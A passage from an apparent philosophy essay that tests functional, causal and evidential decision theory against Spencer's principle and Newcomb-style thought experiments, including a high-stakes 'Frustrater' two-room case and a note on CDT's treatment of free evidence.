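A defender of FDT could read Spencer's principle differently. If the agent's decision procedure had produced "take both", the large box would probably have been empty, so in FDT's sense taking both doesn't guarantee $1,001,000. FDT satisfies the principle on this reading, but only because the reading assumes FDT's account of what an act would bring about. On Spencer's own reading, followers of FDT get the $40 in the two rooms but violate his principle elsewhere. So his argument gives a follower of CDT no reason to adopt FDT unless she first accepts FDT's account.

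The essay's other argument is about the size of the stakes. Suppose Room 1 means burning to death, the envelope holds a cookie, one box brings a year of torment followed by death, and the other brings a very long and blissful life. If the Frustrater is accurate enough, a follower of CDT chooses to burn when she could have gone into the other room and eaten the cookie. She burns every time, whereas a follower of FDT in Bomb burns only if the predictor makes one of her rare mistakes.

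She could try to be resolute by entering Room 2 with a plan to take the cookie and keeping to it. According to the essay, the same resolve would justify leaving the $1,000 in the transparent boxes, which violates dominance under certainty. Someone who wants to keep both that principle and Spencer's has to give up statewise dominance, as EDT does. She may then pay to avoid information and may send $1,000 to the stranger who wrote about her termites. CDT doesn't entirely escape the problem with information. *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, 2023) notes that CDT can also forbid an agent to gather free evidence when gathering it is itself a sign of bad news.
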